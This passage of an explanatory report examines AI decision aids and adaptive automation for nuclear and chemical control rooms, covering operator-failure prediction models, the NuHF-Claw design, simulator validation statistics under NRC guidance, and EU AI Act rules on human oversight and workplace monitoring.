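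The experiment did not test what happens when the AI gives wrong advice and does not correct it. The AI's first explanation of the second fault was wrong, and its first recommendation for the cooling fault did not work, but it soon changed its advice in both cases. Students in the life-support experiments often accepted a wrong diagnosis from an aid that had always been right before, and the chemical-plant results give no reason to expect that people would catch such errors more often there.

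### Predicting who will fail

Abbas and colleagues also wanted to adapt the support to the operator. They used a hidden Markov model, which represents a situation as moving between a few states that nobody can observe directly. Each state makes some observations more likely than others, so the software can infer the probable state from the observations.

For example, suppose that the software puts the chance that an operator is losing control at 10 per cent. It then sees a long pause while the temperature rises, which happens 60 per cent of the time when operators are losing control and 10 per cent of the time when they are not. The new estimate is:

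(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.40

If the operator's state stays the same and the software sees the same pattern again, the estimate rises to 0.80.

The real model had three hidden states and used plant readings, alarms and the participants' actions at the controls, second by second. One state appeared only in runs that participants went on to fail, often well before the failure. Abbas and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.8 per cent for the alarm flood.

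This figure needs a lot of caution. The researchers describe no test on people whose data the model had not already used, and earlier research on workload sensing shows how much that can matter. The model also had access to the plant's own readings. Failure in this scenario meant that the reactor overheated, so the model may partly have been detecting the rise in temperature. A simple temperature trend might have given much the same warning without any information about the operator. The researchers would have to compare the full model with one that used only the plant's readings to show that including the operator's behaviour improved the predictions.

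Abbas and colleagues propose several ways the system could respond when the model predicts failure. It could advise the operator, alert a supervisor, check the operator's actions or offer to take over. A separate reinforcement-learning agent for each type of fault would handle the takeover, and it would act only after the operator had agreed. The researchers acknowledge that telling a supervisor about an operator's state raises ethical questions. The 95.8 per cent figure measures how well the software recognised failure, and the researchers have not yet tested whether any of these responses would prevent it.

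The 2025 paper by Amazu and colleagues tried to predict failure mainly from behaviour. It used records that a plant's control system could already collect, such as how quickly participants switched to manual control, how many alarms they acknowledged and how many displays they opened. This would spare operators from wearing a headset. One of the two methods was logistic regression, which combines the measures into a probability:

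P(failure) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a measure, and each b is a weight that the software estimates from past results. The second method, a Bayesian network, can work even when some measures are missing.

Amazu and colleagues found that some of the measures helped to predict the outcome, but a real-time system could not use all of them as defined. The number of displays opened, for instance, is a total for the whole scenario, so it is not available until the scenario ends. In the alarm flood, "response time" meant the time of the participant's last action before the cooling temperature spiked, so it depended partly on the event that the model was supposed to predict. The model's inputs also included which fault the participant was facing, so it could have predicted more failures for one fault simply because that fault was harder.

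Amazu and colleagues also describe a more realistic study at Halden, in which Braarud tried to classify workload from speech, alarms and activity at the controls. The best methods were right 61 per cent of the time for crews and about 72 per cent of the time when trained for a single operator. These lower figures show how hard it is to judge people from their activity, although workload is not the same as failure.

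### NuHF-Claw, step by step

In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) present a more ambitious design for modern nuclear control rooms in which operators work through screens. It combines large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with a simulated operator and an estimate of human error. Finding the right reading on these screens can be difficult. One navigation sequence in their case study took 11 consecutive actions.

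The system works in five steps:

1. **Fault diagnosis.** A neural network reads 33 measurements from the plant and identifies what has happened. In the case study, it correctly recognised that the generator had disconnected from part of the electrical system.
2. **Procedure map.** Software matches each instruction in the written procedure to the screens and buttons that the operator needs. This is meant to stop the language model from inventing steps.
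3. **Simulated operator.** A model of human perception, memory and movement called ACT-R works through the same steps and estimates how long a person would take. A language model writes the code for it.
4. **Error probability.** Another component uses a language model and the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method to judge the performance shaping factors and estimate the chance of a mental error.
5. **Approval gate.** A Bayesian network combines the results into a single risk. If the risk is low, the system may help the operator to find the right screen. If it is high, the system can only suggest an action and explain the risk, and the operator must approve the action before anything happens.

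The third step produces an error probability of its own, because an operator can do everything correctly but too slowly. The system assumes that the logarithm of the time required follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.28. Suppose that the simulated operator needs 10 minutes in a typical run and that the plant allows 15. If Z is a value drawn from a standard bell curve, the chance of being too slow is:

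P(Z > ln(15 ÷ 10) ÷ 0.28) = P(Z > 1.45) ≈ 0.07

If real operators typically need 12.5 minutes, the chance is about 0.26, so a 2.5-minute error in the simulation would make the system underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three.

The fourth step takes up to 150 seconds. That may be acceptable for a slow shutdown, but not when a crew has to act within a minute.

A more basic weakness of the gate is that it requires approval when the system estimates that the operator is overloaded or likely to make a mistake, which is when the operator is least able to judge a suggestion. Abbas and colleagues' proposal to automate after confirmation has the same problem. Requiring approval usefully stops the software from acting alone, but it was a poor safeguard for the Patriot crews and could be just as weak for an overloaded operator.

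### What the NuHF-Claw test shows

Xiao and colleagues tested the system with recordings of three graduate students in nuclear science, although the paper later refers to six participants. They carried out shutdown procedures on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, for 20 to 40 minutes each, with a reward for working quickly. The researchers recorded the students' screens, cursor movements and clicks.

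The data came from live people, but none of the students was a licensed operator, and the paper describes no session in which anyone received NuHF-Claw's advice. The study also did not compare people working with the assistant and without it.

Xiao and colleagues write that the simulated operator's times closely matched those of the students, but they do not say how large the differences were. They also report that its workload estimates agreed with questionnaires. Even a close match would mean little, because the study had so few people and they all followed familiar procedures. The students marked each step on a card as they went, which eliminated skipped steps, so the recordings contained none for the system to predict.

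The case study shows that the parts can work together on data from a realistic simulator. The paper's abstract also reports that the system can restrain unsafe recommendations, but the case study describes no unsafe recommendation for the gate to stop. A direct test would feed the gate wrong advice and count how often the gate let it through, and how often operators then approved it.

### Other trials with people

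The closest nuclear counterpart to the chemical-plant experiment is a much older study, published in 2012 by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used a decision aid to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, the aid reduced both errors and decision time by 25 per cent, and participants reported a lower mental workload. This is better evidence that a decision aid reduces mistakes than the chemical-plant programme provides. But choosing the right procedure is only part of handling an accident, and these participants were also students.

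Kang and Lee (2022) designed a system for the first stage of a nuclear emergency and reported that it cut the number of tasks by 95 per cent in scenario tests. A crew with far fewer tasks would probably work faster, but the number of tasks does not measure whether the crew would notice a wrong instruction. The system also followed fixed rules, so it is less suited to situations its designers had not foreseen.

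Balaji and colleagues (2023) tested a simulated operator more directly than the NuHF-Claw case study did. They used eye-tracking data to build a model of a process operator and compared it with 11 people handling a disturbance. The model diagnosed the cause, took the necessary control actions and generally behaved like the people. This supports the idea that software can imitate an operator in a well-defined task, but it doesn't show that the software can tell when a particular operator is about to make a mistake.

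### What plants are using in late 2026

AI is already spreading through US nuclear plants, but mostly for work with documents:

| Use | Example | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching documents and past events | NIVA and Nuclearn's products | In use at many US plants |
| Help with troubleshooting | A new assistant for NIVA | In development |
| Advice during an upset | NuHF-Claw | Research on a simulator |
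| Automatic reactor control | Microsoft's work with the US Department of Energy | Research at national laboratories |

The California company Atomic Canyon made NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, available to the whole US nuclear fleet in August after a six-month pilot, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). Early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. One part of NIVA answers questions from regulations, industry guidance and technical reports. Another finds records of similar events at other plants, even when the wording differs. The underlying search model was trained on more than 53 million pages from the NRC.

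Atomic Canyon had already installed a related system, announced in 2024, at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. That system connects to a plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. A competitor, Nuclearn, says it has more than 65 US partners. *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reports that nearly all of the 94 US reactors have been offered AI this year and that most have accepted.

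*IEEE Spectrum* reports that people oversee the language models from both companies and that the models "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Atomic Canyon describes the launch of NIVA as a move into "everyday operational use", but this does not mean that NIVA helps to run a reactor. The company's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions in the short or long term, according to 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the US plants.

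*Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy whose plans include using AI to automate reactor control at national laboratories. Such AI control differs from the automatic protection systems that reactors have had for decades, such as those that started the emergency pumps at North Anna.

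The line between searching documents and giving advice may become harder to draw. Atomic Canyon planned to begin a pilot of its troubleshooting assistant before the end of 2026. Engineers who use it to investigate a faulty pump over several days will have time to check its answers, but it becomes a decision aid if a crew uses it during an upset, even if it has no connection to the controls. Even ordinary document search could influence a crew, because a tool that ranked an unapproved draft above the official procedure could encourage the kind of mistake the shift lead made at Marshall.

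## How should an adaptive system be validated, and what do regulators require?

Tests of AI assistants so far fall well short of what US regulators expect of a new nuclear control room. The regulators look for integrated system validation, in which crews run the finished design on a simulator, with its procedures, displays and software, to show that people and equipment together can operate the plant safely. NUREG-0711 describes how NRC staff should judge these tests, and a companion document, NUREG-0700, gives detailed guidelines for displays, alarms and controls. A control room can follow all of these guidelines and still fail validation, because the crew may be unable to use the parts together in an emergency.

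### Real crews and pass marks set beforehand

Under NUREG-0711, the participants should be licensed operators, not trainers or engineers. The company should not pick crews known for good performance, people who worked on the design, or people who took part in earlier evaluations. The testers should be independent of the designers. The chemical-plant and NuHF-Claw studies, which relied mostly on students, would not qualify as validations, though neither was intended as one.

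The scenarios should include failed sensors, lost displays, sudden jumps in workload after a quiet period and, where possible, work at hours when people are tired. The NRC warns against relying too much on textbook accidents that fit the procedures. Its harder examples include a steam generator tube rupture with failed radiation monitors, much like the scenario in which half of the Halden crews failed.

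For each scenario, the company has to state in advance which measures decide the result and what counts as a pass. Otherwise, a company whose crews took 22 minutes to isolate a generator could decide afterwards that 25 was acceptable. The pass mark can come from an engineering requirement, the performance of an existing control room or expert judgement. Measures that don't decide the result, such as how long operators spend searching for a display, help explain a failure.

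The NRC also advises against assigning scenarios to crews at random. Randomisation works well with many crews, but with only a handful, one crew could easily get most of the hard scenarios. Testers should instead balance the scenarios and their order across crews.

### What an adaptive system adds

O'Hara and Higgins found that designers and reviewers of adaptive automation had relatively few guidelines. NUREG-0711 provides some guidance, because its scenarios include automation failures and changes in workload, but it is easiest to apply to a design that behaves the same way for every crew. An adaptive system may help one crew and not another in the same scenario, so the two crews are in effect testing different systems.

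A validation would therefore have to cover at least six more things. The examples are invented:

| What to test | Example | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every configuration | A tube rupture at each setting, including those the system rarely chooses | The crew misses the deadline for isolating the generator |
| Transitions | The system hands back control of a water level in the middle of a procedure | For a time, nobody controls the level |
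| Wrong triggers | An operator's heart rate is high after climbing stairs | An unneeded change disrupts the work |
| Missed triggers | An overloaded operator's index stays below the threshold | The crew waits for help that doesn't come |
| Wrong advice | A false valve indicator misleads the system | The crew follows the advice |
| Loss of the system | The software freezes during an alarm flood | The crew does not notice, or can't do the task by hand |

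Testers would have to cause these events deliberately, by making the trigger misfire or feeding the software a false reading, without telling the crew which scenarios contain a fault. The crew should also have the same training and experience with the system as operators in the plant would, because people who have just watched it fail are more careful than usual.

### How many trials are enough?

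Suppose that a crew using the system fails a task with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 14 trials this gives 0.19, so even a system that fails almost one time in five could plausibly produce 14 clean runs. (The Bayesian range for the same result at Halden ended at 0.13, because it started from a prior distribution.) Ruling out lower failure rates takes many more trials:

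| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |

The testers must decide beforehand how many failures to allow. If they keep adding trials whenever one fails, the bound is no longer valid.

Repeating the test with the same crews is cheaper but provides less evidence. Fourteen crews could complete 308 runs by doing 22 each. If results from the same crew have a correlation of only 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 21 × 0.1, or 3.1. That leaves the equivalent of about 99 independent trials and raises the upper bound from 1 to about 3 per cent. The crews would also start to recognise the scenarios.

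Comparing the new system with the old one has the same problem. Testers would need about 200 independent runs with each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in failures from 20 to 10 per cent.

The number of trials an adaptive system needs also grows with the number of settings. A system that can adjust alarm filtering, diagnosis and valve control separately, each at three levels, has 27 configurations and 702 possible changes from one to another. Testing each of these 729 items 59 times would take 43,011 runs. If all three functions always change together, there are only three configurations and six changes, and the same standard takes 531 runs. That is still more than most programmes could run, but the reduction is a strong argument for giving an adaptive system very few settings.

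Simulator trials with crews can rule out frequent failures but not rare ones. A plant that needs a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has to get the rest of its assurance from the design, for instance by limiting what the software can do and keeping protection systems that do not depend on it.

### When the system changes after the test

Trials test only the version that the crews used. The NRC expects a new validation when a modification may change operators' tasks, make them more demanding or interfere with other displays and procedures. It might not expect one if the change is minor and should have little effect on workload or error.

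Engineers can often tell in advance which changes to conventional equipment are minor. This is harder with software that learns from data, because retraining it to recognise pump faults better might also change how it diagnoses valve faults. Rerunning the old scenarios on the new version would reveal some of these side effects, but not how crews respond when its advice fails in unfamiliar ways.

Adapting separately to each operator weakens the evidence further. With 40 operators, 299 trials amount to about seven for each version of the system, and seven clean runs give an upper bound of about 35 per cent on that version's failure rate. Pooling the results is reasonable only if the versions still behave similarly. A designer could ensure this by letting the software adjust only one threshold for each operator, within fixed limits, and testing crews with the threshold at each limit.

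The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a system is substantially modified, but changes that occur as the system learns do not count if the provider specified them in the original assessment. This gives companies a reason to set limits in advance, although safety still depends on how well those limits are tested.

After the simulator, a plant could introduce the system in stages. In silent running, the software works on live data beside the operators and records what it would have done, but shows them nothing. This produces far more data than a simulator. Ten control rooms running it for a year would give 87,600 hours, and if it produced no false triggers in that time, the 95 per cent upper bound on their rate would be:

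3 ÷ 87,600 ≈ 1 in 29,000 hours

That is about one false trigger in three years for a single control room. But a year of silent running may include no serious accident, so it provides little evidence about whether the system would miss a trigger during one. Replaying records of past accidents would help with this. Silent running also can't show how operators react, since they never see the output. That requires another stage in which operators receive advice but the software cannot act.

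Monitoring has to continue once the system is in full use. A plant would need to log each trigger and what the operator did next, and test crews regularly with the help switched off, so that the system's successes don't hide a loss of skill. It should also decide beforehand which events would return the software to silent running. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets companies test more kinds of high-risk AI in real conditions, subject to safeguards. It also requires the European Commission to publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on monitoring systems after their release.

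### Who should have the last word?

A validated system still needs a rule for disagreements with the crew. The conditions in this table are a judgement based on the research on consent, takeovers and false alarms, not a published standard:

| Rule | Time available | Consequences | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Enough for the crew to do the whole task themselves | A wrong action could do serious harm, and waiting costs little | Deciding whether to restart a pipeline |
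| Action with consent | Longer than crews take to check a proposal in the simulator | A wrong action would be hard to undo | Isolating a steam generator |
| Action unless vetoed | Enough to check, but a busy crew may not reply | Doing nothing is worse than a mistaken action, which the crew can reverse | Starting a backup pump |
| Automatic override | Shorter than crews can reliably respond, from seconds to about a minute | Doing nothing could be disastrous, and the action is safe even if mistaken | Shutting down a reactor |

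At least one grid control room already uses AI advice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool to reach the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. To reduce both overreliance and disuse, the tool presents evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This seems sensible because the control-room operator has to compare the options, but doing so would take too long in an emergency that allows only a minute.

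Requiring the operator's consent is a safeguard only if the operator has the time and information to refuse, which the Patriot crews mostly lacked. A veto depends even more on attention, because the action goes ahead if the operator is distracted. A veto therefore suits actions that are acceptable by default, and the veto period has to be longer than the time crews take to check.

For automatic action, a simple calculation shows how certain the system needs to be. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, L the loss if nobody acts and C the cost of acting needlessly. Acting is better than doing nothing when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

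p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a needless shutdown costs $1 million and an unchecked fault costs $100 million, the system should act when the chance of a real fault is above about 1 per cent. Even the alarm described earlier, which signalled a real fault only 9 per cent of the time, would justify a shutdown. If the mistaken action would do as much harm as the fault, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Stopping the emergency injection while the reactor still needs it could be that harmful, so the same alarm would not justify stopping it. The calculation assumes that the crew would not act in time, which testers can check in a simulator.

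Blocking an action the crew wants to take is harder to defend than taking one they have missed. Software that enforced the diagnostic chart at Palo Verde, for example, would have made matters worse. Requiring the crew to confirm a suspected mistake is usually better than blocking it, unless the action would be immediately catastrophic.

Automation can also hand over a problem too late. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed assistant for grid operators that sends an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions. This warning would give operators time to rebuild their understanding before they have to take over.

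### What is binding at the end of 2026

| Text | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Inferring emotions at work | Binding since 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk AI | In law, but applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| European Commission guidelines | How to interpret the Act | Not binding |
| NUREG-0711 and NUREG-0700 | Reviewing nuclear control rooms | Guidance for NRC staff, not binding in itself |
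| Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators' paper (2024) | AI in nuclear applications | Advice to developers |
| European aviation agency's concept paper (2024) | Machine learning in aviation | Guidance, not binding |

In US nuclear regulation, only laws, NRC regulations, licences and orders are legally binding, according to the NRC's disclaimer in O'Hara and Higgins's review. But companies have good reason to follow guidance that NRC reviewers will use. NRC regulations have long allowed only licensed operators to handle a reactor's controls, and have required an operator's knowledge and consent for other operations that could affect its power. Such rules have coexisted with automatic protection systems for decades, but they would be an obstacle for an AI that adjusted power without telling anyone.

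The NRC's strategic plan for AI, published in 2023, prepares the agency to review AI but doesn't set requirements for operators. Its levels of autonomy range from AI that only supplies insight to AI that makes decisions without human intervention. In September 2024, the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper discusses human factors, how AI fits into existing plant systems and how to manage AI throughout its life, but it doesn't create a separate approval process for AI.

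The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on AI distinguishes cooperation, in which tasks are divided in advance, from collaboration, in which the person and the AI can reallocate them in real time. Adaptive help for air traffic controllers would probably count as collaboration whenever it changed who does what. The agency began consulting on more formal provisions in November 2025. The AI Act affects most of aviation indirectly, by requiring the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules. The 2026 amendments extended this duty to more parts of aviation law.

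### When does an assistant count as high-risk?

The AI Act's oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. The 2026 amendments delayed the rules for these components from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

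The amendments also changed what counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for user assistance, efficiency or convenience, with no bearing on safety, does not qualify. An adaptive system would still qualify if its failure put people in danger, even if the company described it as a convenience that reduces workload.

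Applying this to control rooms is difficult. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies an AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown. But it excludes an AI that warns the grid control centre of a coming outage so that the operator can switch loads. The Commission reasons that this tool is only one of several precautions, and that a false warning does not itself cause an outage.

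That reasoning doesn't account for missed warnings. Skitka's experiment showed that a warning tool can cause people to miss problems they would otherwise have noticed, even if the tool never operates the controls. The examples come from draft guidelines, which *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes as "a narrow gateway" to high-risk status.

A nuclear control room would probably fall under electricity supply. Chemical plants and oil pipelines are not on the list, so an assistant at a depot like Buncefield would have to qualify in another way, possibly under the Act's separate category for employment. That category includes AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour, or that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. Software that watches an operator and takes over tasks when performance drops appears to fit this description in any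 industry. If so, once these rules apply in December 2027, an employer would have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

### Monitoring the operator

Article 5 of the AI Act already bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons (Wolters Kluwer, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines treat fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. A system that detects a pilot's fatigue to prevent an accident is therefore outside the ban. The same should hold for one that detects fatigue in a reactor operator.

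Stress is more difficult, because the guidelines interpret the safety exception narrowly and do not accept general monitoring of stress at work as a safety measure. Mental workload is not obviously an emotion, but it is hard to separate from stress, so a plant that set out to measure workload could end up with a system that infers stress. The plant would have a better case if it used the signal only for immediate help in safety-critical tasks, deleted the data soon afterwards and kept it away from managers who assess performance. Data protection law also applies, and gives health data extra protection.

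The guidelines are not binding, and courts may interpret the ban differently. Regulators have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, but about a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reported that none had announced any action. Companies therefore have no decided cases to help them judge what the ban covers.

### Does naming an overseer make oversight effective?

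According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must enable its overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Supporters of such rules can reasonably argue that having someone with the power to stop a machine is better than having nobody, and that assigning responsibility discourages careless use.

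Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts too much responsibility on AI providers, although automation bias also depends on the design and on the setting in which people use it. They also point out that the duty to make people aware of the bias will be hard to enforce. In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green objected more broadly that people often cannot perform the oversight that policies assign to them, and that their presence can make a flawed system seem acceptable. He proposed requiring institutions to justify using an algorithm, and to show that human oversight of it works, before they adopt it.

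The experimental evidence mostly supports the critics. In the life-support experiment, many students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis despite warnings and instructions to check it. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately. Pairs in Skitka's study made as many errors as people working alone. Separate verification may work better, but only if the second person doesn't simply defer to the first.

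Article 14 also requires a stop button that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". If an adaptive system in a control room is doing half of an overloaded operator's work, switching it off returns all of that work at once. Stopping safely might mean handing tasks back one at a time, or passing them to simpler automation.

A company can test whether oversight works. It could plant wrong advice in realistic scenarios, with the operators, staffing and time pressure of an ordinary shift, and count how often the overseer catches it. If 29 independent overseers all caught it, the miss rate would probably be below 10 per cent. Proof that they had attended a course on automation bias would be much weaker evidence that oversight works.
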